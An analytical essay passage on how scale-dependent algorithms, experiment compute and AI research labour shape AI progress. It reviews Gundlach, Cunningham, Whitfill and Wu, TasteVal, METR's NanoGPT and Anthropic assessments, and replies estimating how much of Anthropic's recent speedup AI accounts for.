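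The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. If a company trained a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design, its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. There would be no growth compared with an ordinary transformer, since the company's model is ahead by a factor of two at every scale. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend could predict rapid algorithmic progress even though the company had discovered nothing new.

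Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay by James Tillman, estimates how much slower progress would have been on fixed compute. The first version of the Gundlach paper projected a 21,400-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by 2025 with growing compute, but only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. By the essay's calculation, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months with constant compute. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the one-time move to the transformer.

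The NanoGPT speedrun provides an independent check at small scale. Since 2024, programmers have competed in it to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the contest's records to estimate that efficiency at this size had improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. The experiments give nearly the same rate at 10^18 FLOP. But from 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun implies 6.8-fold, so the experiments probably missed some innovations. The speedrun may also overstate progress, since some of its tricks work only at one size.

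Pretraining at a fixed size has therefore kept improving at a useful rate. An improvement of 1.6 times a year compounds to about 10 times in five years, compared with about 240 times at the usual estimate of three times a year.

### How uncertain the extrapolation is

The gain of 3,360 depends heavily on how well LSTMs would do with far more compute than these experiments used. The final experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors, and the largest used about 10^17 FLOP. The projection to 2023 extends the trends by about five orders of magnitude.

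Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing any measured result, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case.

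They also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs. Other errors could mean that scale matters more than the paper suggests. It treats mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

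Some improvements instead become less useful as compute grows. According to the same essay, one study found that filtering the training text helps when compute is limited, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments cover only pretraining. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain. Better data is a more natural explanation. Reinforcement learning also contributed, and Forethought thinks it probably depends on scale too. Small models trained this way often stop improving early. But nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

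### What happens when compute stops growing

A toy formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows what strong dependence on scale would mean. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, the usual formula for capability is A times T. In their toy formula, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Suppose A starts at 10 and triples every year, while T starts at 100.

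| Year | A | Usual formula, T fixed | Toy formula, T fixed | Toy formula, T also tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 | 729,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 | 6,561,000 |

With fixed compute, the two formulas give the same result for two years. In the third year A passes T, and capability stops at T squared, or 10,000, however much the algorithms improve. Until then, 1% more algorithm quality brings 1% more capability. After that, compute is a bottleneck in the strict sense, because better algorithms add nothing while 1% more compute raises capability by about 2%.

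When compute is growing, A never catches up with T, so the limit never appears. The usual formula could therefore fit data from a period of rapid compute growth perfectly and still give a badly wrong forecast for a period without such growth.

Real algorithms do not stop helping so abruptly. The transformer beat the LSTM even in the smallest comparisons, and the speedrun shows continued gains at a fixed size. The toy formula is useful as one extreme, with the usual formula at the other.

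Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past dependence on scale may not continue. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute made those algorithms worth finding. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency to look for inventions that make good use of whatever is becoming plentiful. If compute stopped growing, or if a company asked an AI system to improve itself on fixed compute, researchers or the AI might look instead for methods that get more out of smaller training runs. Academic labs already do this to some extent.

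Epoch AI is more doubtful and asks why researchers have not already found such methods if they are easy to find. Lack of incentive is only part of the answer, because many researchers have never had access to large computers and so have had good reason to look for methods that work well on small ones. They have made steady gains, but have apparently found nothing at small scale comparable to what the transformer achieved at large scale. But the leading companies have far more researchers and money than academic labs, and they have never had to search under a fixed limit on compute.

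Forethought adds that dependence on scale makes past progress a less reliable guide, so forecasts based on it could be too high or too low. Each increase in compute may open up new algorithms that nobody could usefully have tested before. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing at 10^27 FLOP might still have many such algorithms left to find. Researchers could infer little about how many from slow progress at 10^18 FLOP, a scale they have explored for years.

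### How much compute past innovations needed

In the Epoch AI article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) divided innovations into two groups. Compute-independent advances help in small models and keep helping in larger ones. Compute-dependent advances help little or even do harm at small scale, and become useful only with a lot of compute.

Josephson's team tested several innovations on a model with 165 million parameters, and three compute-independent ones together gave a gain of about 3.5. Published estimates for the transformer, which the team classed as compute-dependent, are 10 to 50 at large scale. Another compute-dependent innovation is multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that saves memory. Its value was hard to see in the small models of the time because memory was not a serious constraint, but it became important as models grew.

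The division between innovations is less clear than it looks. The team tested only one model size and relied partly on published work to classify each innovation. Its definition implies that the transformer should help little at small scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found a substantial gain there.

Josephson's main example of progress under a hardware limit is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers faced US export controls on advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on faster chips. This suggests that a shortage of chips can push a lab to be more efficient, as the argument about directed research predicts. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, so the case does not show what a lab could do with a small computer.

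Researchers may not need a large computer to discover an algorithm, even if the algorithm needs one to show its full value. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the total compute behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 at full speed |
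|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, for dividing text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
| RMSNorm, for keeping values inside the network in a stable range (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 38 hours |
| FlashAttention, for moving less data to and from a chip's memory (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days |

Developing the transformer took only one machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of computation, usually because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed no long training run to test. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, the development of ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many processors, used hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

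Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Forethought thinks a cap on the size of training runs would work better than people used to believe. Both can be right, because Barnett's conclusion is about the compute needed to find an algorithm and Forethought's is about the compute needed to benefit from it. Under a strict cap, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but it would have been much less useful.

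The catalog probably understates how much compute research takes, because it includes only the experiments in published papers about successful ideas. It leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work testing whether ideas still helped in larger models. It also counts every innovation equally, so the half that would have survived a compute cap may have accounted for much more or less than half of the progress.

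The compute used to develop each innovation is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware performance per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP of experiments, several times the compute used to train GPT-3. Researchers may be using more compute partly because they have more of it, so these figures may exceed the minimum that new ideas require.

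## Whether experiments would limit automated AI research

Suppose an AI company could add a million AI researchers, each as good as its human staff. They would have far more ideas than people do, but testing those ideas takes chips. If the company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, it can still run only 100. Research then speeds up only to the extent that the AI researchers choose better experiments, design them to use less computing power or learn more from each one. The AI researchers also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for experiments.

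In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems match top human researchers at today's running costs, a leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. Research labor could therefore grow more than a hundredfold while the supply of chips stayed the same. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether compute would then limit progress.

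### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. According to press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and the total at about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models released around that time cost about $500 million.

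The least certain item is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Even with the highest figures for chips, time and price, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports similar shares at two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

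Besides experiments, the remainder paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released. Experiments also get less computation per dollar than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs and while people fix failed jobs.

This spending gives a rough idea of how much compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research with respect to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. By that estimate, 1% more labor would raise research output by about 0.33%, and 1% more of everything else, mostly compute, would raise it by about 0.67%. These figures apply only to small changes, and the effect of a very large increase in labor depends on how well labor can replace compute.

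### A hundredfold increase in research labor

Economists often describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (σ). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labor. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. All three quantities start at 1. Now suppose that labor rises to 100 and compute stays at 1:

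- If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.
- If σ is 1, output is the square root of 100, or 10.
- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or 1.98.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with 10,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

The result also depends on the weights. If labor has a weight of one third, as the spending figures suggest, the middle case gives 4.6 instead of 10.

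One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital. If the same were true of AI research, a hundredfold increase in labor would speed it up about fourfold, and no increase could speed it up more than about sixfold. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks, thinks the elasticity in AI research is higher, most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, more labor could speed up research at most 32-fold. Across his range, a hundredfold increase in labor would speed up research six- to tenfold, and a 10,000-fold increase would speed it up 15- to 100-fold, so the exact elasticity matters much more as labor grows.

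### Two estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, σ, from the choices of DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that minimizes its costs responds by using more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more. If the relative price of compute halves, the company should use four times as much compute per employee when σ is 2, twice as much when σ is 1, and the same amount when σ is 0.

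Whitfill and Wu's first version of the model treats research compute itself as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. The two would then be good substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not limit how far progress could go.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, those on the scale of the company's largest training runs. Chip-hours became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

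Neither estimate is reliable. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. They based the ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Both results would be the same for any constant ratio, but they could change if the ratio varied over the decade. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which partly explains why the equation fits the data closely. It also means that the second estimate depends only on how the number of employees moved with prices.

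The first version could overestimate substitution. Companies bought more compute for reasons other than its price, including the discovery that larger models work better, and the calculation counts all of this as substitution. The estimate drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but a value below one would make the inputs complements.

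The choice between the two versions matters a great deal. If the elasticity is below one, algorithmic progress could keep accelerating on fixed compute only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. This effect would have to be so strong that a fixed human staff would eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The choice depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and Chan and colleagues say nobody has the data to tell. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and compute research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

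### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson gives several reasons not to apply estimates from manufacturing to AI research. Most of these estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, AI researchers can shrink their experiments, an option with no close equivalent in a washing machine factory.

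His first way around a shortage of chips is to run smaller experiments. If tests with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run predict its result, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full run. Scaling laws show that this works for some questions, such as how far the loss will fall when developers enlarge a model of the same design. It works less well for scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage may be slight or invisible in a small test. To avoid a ceiling altogether, researchers would also have to keep shrinking the experiments, because a fixed thousandfold saving raises the number of experiments only once and leaves the elasticity unchanged.

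Davidson also points out that over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, though it is weaker than it looks because much of the measured progress may have come from using the transformer at increasing scale rather than from new discoveries.

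His second way is to choose experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models do this on eight unpublished research problems, such as selecting training data and training small language models:

1. The model under test proposes an experiment but writes no code.
2. A second AI system, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment on a single H100 and reports the result.
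3. The model studies the report and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 experts, at least two per problem, to do the same job with the same coding system. They compared each model with the best expert attempt. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

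Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (range 1.15 to 4.37). On these problems, replacing the expert with the model had the same effect as using a chip 2.3 times as fast. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for another year, the multiplier would grow sixteenfold. However, the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent improvement was mainly in how quickly models reached good results.

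The tests were also easier than much of the research at a leading company. Each problem came with a fast, accurate way of scoring solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no newly invented components. The experts' submissions contained none either, so 40 chip-hours may be too little to invent one.

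A researcher who could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that random variation allows. The trend suggests that models will not close 90% of the gap until around 2030.

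The study also tried directly to replace experiments with reasoning. In one test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while it waited for results. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%, but the range for that factor was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect.

Davidson's third way is to use the chips more efficiently. AI engineers could keep them busy between experiments and write faster code, but if the chips already do useful arithmetic at a quarter of their rated speed, these gains can't exceed a factor of four.

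Better algorithms have no such obvious limit. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Davidson thinks this undermines the original objection. But the company's best model also improves when training becomes more efficient. Whitfill and Wu point out that if useful experiments must match that model in scale, the company can't run any more of them than before. Davidson's reply therefore holds only if smaller experiments are useful too.

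Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would probably speed up software progress at least tenfold. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a skeptic could believe in a low ceiling. In 2025, he estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

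### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole production function. They ask whether AI's contribution to research is now large enough for progress to keep speeding up with human labor and hardware held fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

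1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
2. The second number is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this.
3. The third is how much better algorithms raise the ECI. They use 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e, the same as for training compute.

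The second number must therefore be at least 1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15% more research per ECI point. If algorithms improve by 1%, the ECI rises by 0.065 points, and at 15.4% per point, research effort rises by 1%. With a return of 1, that is just enough to improve algorithms by another 1%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI was not yet making researchers more productive then. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of only about 0.56%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold increase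 in productivity.

The fourfold figure, which comes from a survey, is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, whereas the condition concerns research as a whole, which needs experiments too. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower the elasticity of research output with respect to labor. If that elasticity is one third, quadrupling labor produces only 1.6 times the research, or about 3% per ECI point.

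Averaging over 16 points could instead understate the value of recent points. AI agents became useful for research only gradually, so the latest points were probably worth more than the first. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold.

The return to research is almost as uncertain, and it changes the threshold. The table holds the 6.5 fixed and varies only the return. The row for 1.2 to 1.9 uses estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three areas of AI research.

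| Basis for the return to research | Return | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, as in small models of fixed size | 0.43 | 36% |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 1 | 15% |
| Estimates for three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 13% to 8% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's 2026 best guess | 2.1 | 7% |

At the return in the last row, 9% per point would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

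The 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but using it means treating better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute, which may be wrong if algorithms depend on scale. It is also probably too high as a measure of compute alone, and a lower value would raise the threshold. Together, the uncertainties are too large for the gap between 9% and 15% to show whether acceleration has become self-sustaining. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies would need to measure, above all how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents.

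### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) measured the contribution of AI labor more directly by giving agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a research problem that people had already worked on for almost two years. By March 2026, contributors had cut the training time of a small language model from 45 minutes to 85.56 seconds. METR started six agents, each running on a different model, from that record. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 chips.

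METR compared the agents with people by what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR judged that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work that went into each record.

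The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress and mistook random variation in training time for improvements. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, comparable to one or two human contributions. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The agents found cheap improvements early but gained little more after spending a few thousand dollars. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

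Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks that the agents ran many of them wastefully and that cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the final speedup. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept. One of the two human contributors whom METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each of the two had used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing in total, and the human contributors often worked on a single chip.

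The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% speedup from human work costs $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The comparison also includes the chips agents use but not the chips people use. The Decoder pointed out that METR had not tested the newest models at the time, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results were more favorable partly because they used newer models and partly because their problems were new, so many simple improvements were still available. In the speedrun, people had already found most of these. An agent that is good at finding simple improvements will therefore look much better on a new problem than on one experts have worked on for years.

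The speedrun's experiments are also unusually cheap. At $2.50 per chip-hour, one training run on its eight chips costs about 50 cents. METR notes that testing a change to the pretraining of a leading model may require millions of dollars of compute. A shortage of good ideas limited the agents in the speedrun, but the same agents could run out of compute first if each test cost a million dollars.

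## What evidence from inside AI companies shows

The leading companies run the most expensive AI experiments, and outsiders know only what those companies publish or let them see. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is valuable because METR saw far more than the public does.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for such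 work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly to analyze the data.

The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try those models itself and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The removed evidence may not be decisive, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations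 were unsure what to make of it.

### How much faster

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (range 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when the newest unreleased models were added. Adding those models also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

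The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Any such index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which determines how many points a given improvement is worth. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later speedup look larger.

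On the benchmark data alone, some acceleration is likely, but its size is very uncertain. METR's conclusion that the acceleration is about twofold also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. That conclusion surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What caused it

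METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in a comment on the METR report, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes on LessWrong. Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models and does not appear in Anthropic's, whose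 later speedup was about the same size. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

A lasting change in the trend fits both explanations, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, so this one could have contributed at the start of the acceleration. The disagreement is over why progress was still fast a year later, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing this to AI are redacted.

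### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole speedup. Suppose they used to account for two thirds of progress. Doubling the total then requires them to improve 2.5 times as fast, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2. If they accounted for half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
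2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor must grow by the square of the speedup, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring and growth in compute used to make up for this, but Anthropic's human staff is still growing at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to hold the new pace, and after several months Cotra guesses that it must be worth about ten times the original labor.

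A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. By Redwood Research's definition, AI gives Anthropic a fourfold gain if the company would be just as well off with no AI assistance but with every technical employee doing four hours of work per hour. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

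The second step depends heavily on the exponent for labor. If that exponent is one third, as the spending figures in the previous section suggest, speeding up algorithms two- to threefold takes 8 to 27 times the labor. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, it takes 3.5 to 7.4 times the labor.

Cotra finds some support in what Anthropic's employees say. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People are also poor judges of their own speedup when AI accelerates only the most visible part of their work.

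Two more careful estimates are lower, though they measure different things. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Using several economic models, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from this figure that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling.

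The other estimate comes from an experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight working hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives a trained model further training. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a poll. However, the experiment compares two models from the same year, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It also tested only one engineering task with a clear score.

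### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. In a late November reply, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this leaves out the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas on.

Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula for software progress, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive:

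1. If experiment compute stays on its old path, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14.
2. An extra chip is now also worth 2.14 times as much as before, because it has more good ideas to test. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until their value falls back to their cost. This happens when experiment compute has also grown fourfold.
3. Progress then speeds up by 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 2.14 × 1.87 = 4.

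On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of this speedup and compute for 45%, however large the productivity gain. METR's 80% therefore splits into 44% for AI's labor and 36% for experiment compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

The second step assumes that each additional chip costs as much as the last. This is probably false, since extra chips have to come from a tight market or from the company's own training runs and customers. If the cost rises with each chip, the company should add fewer chips, and more of the credit goes to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's figure that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

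That comparison excludes the 20% that METR attributes to other causes. The table shows the same formula's results for a fourfold gain in labor, with and without those causes.

| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of experiment compute | Experiment compute the company should choose | AI's share, no other causes | AI's share, other causes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15-fold | 2.8 times | 63% | 50% |
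| 1.5-fold | 2 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| No extra compute available | 1 times | 100% | 80% |

AI's share is therefore below half only if the marginal cost rises by no more than about 15% per doubling, and a larger rise is plausible in a year when several labs could not get all the compute they wanted. The broader point is more robust, because experiment compute still supplies a noticeable part of the speedup in every row but the last. Experiment compute would matter more if labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. In that case, according to Barlark's summary, AI's share would stay under 75% even if the cost rose fourfold per doubling.

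Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to its researchers, but this would bring AI's share to 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe, since leading labs constantly review their use of compute.

Part of the disagreement may be about how to assign credit. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI could be credited with the entire speedup, and Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way. How much of the speedup depends on the added chips still matters to anyone who wants to slow AI research by limiting hardware. In the example, holding experiment compute to its old path would reduce the speedup from 4x to 2.14x.

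The argument also lowers Cotra's estimate of labor. She assumes that only labor grew faster than before, so with an exponent of 0.55, speeding up algorithms 2.5-fold takes 5.3 times the labor. If experiment compute grew by the same factor as labor, 2.5 times the labor would be enough, without allowing for discoveries getting harder. That figure is much closer to Kwa's lower bound than to the Slack polls.

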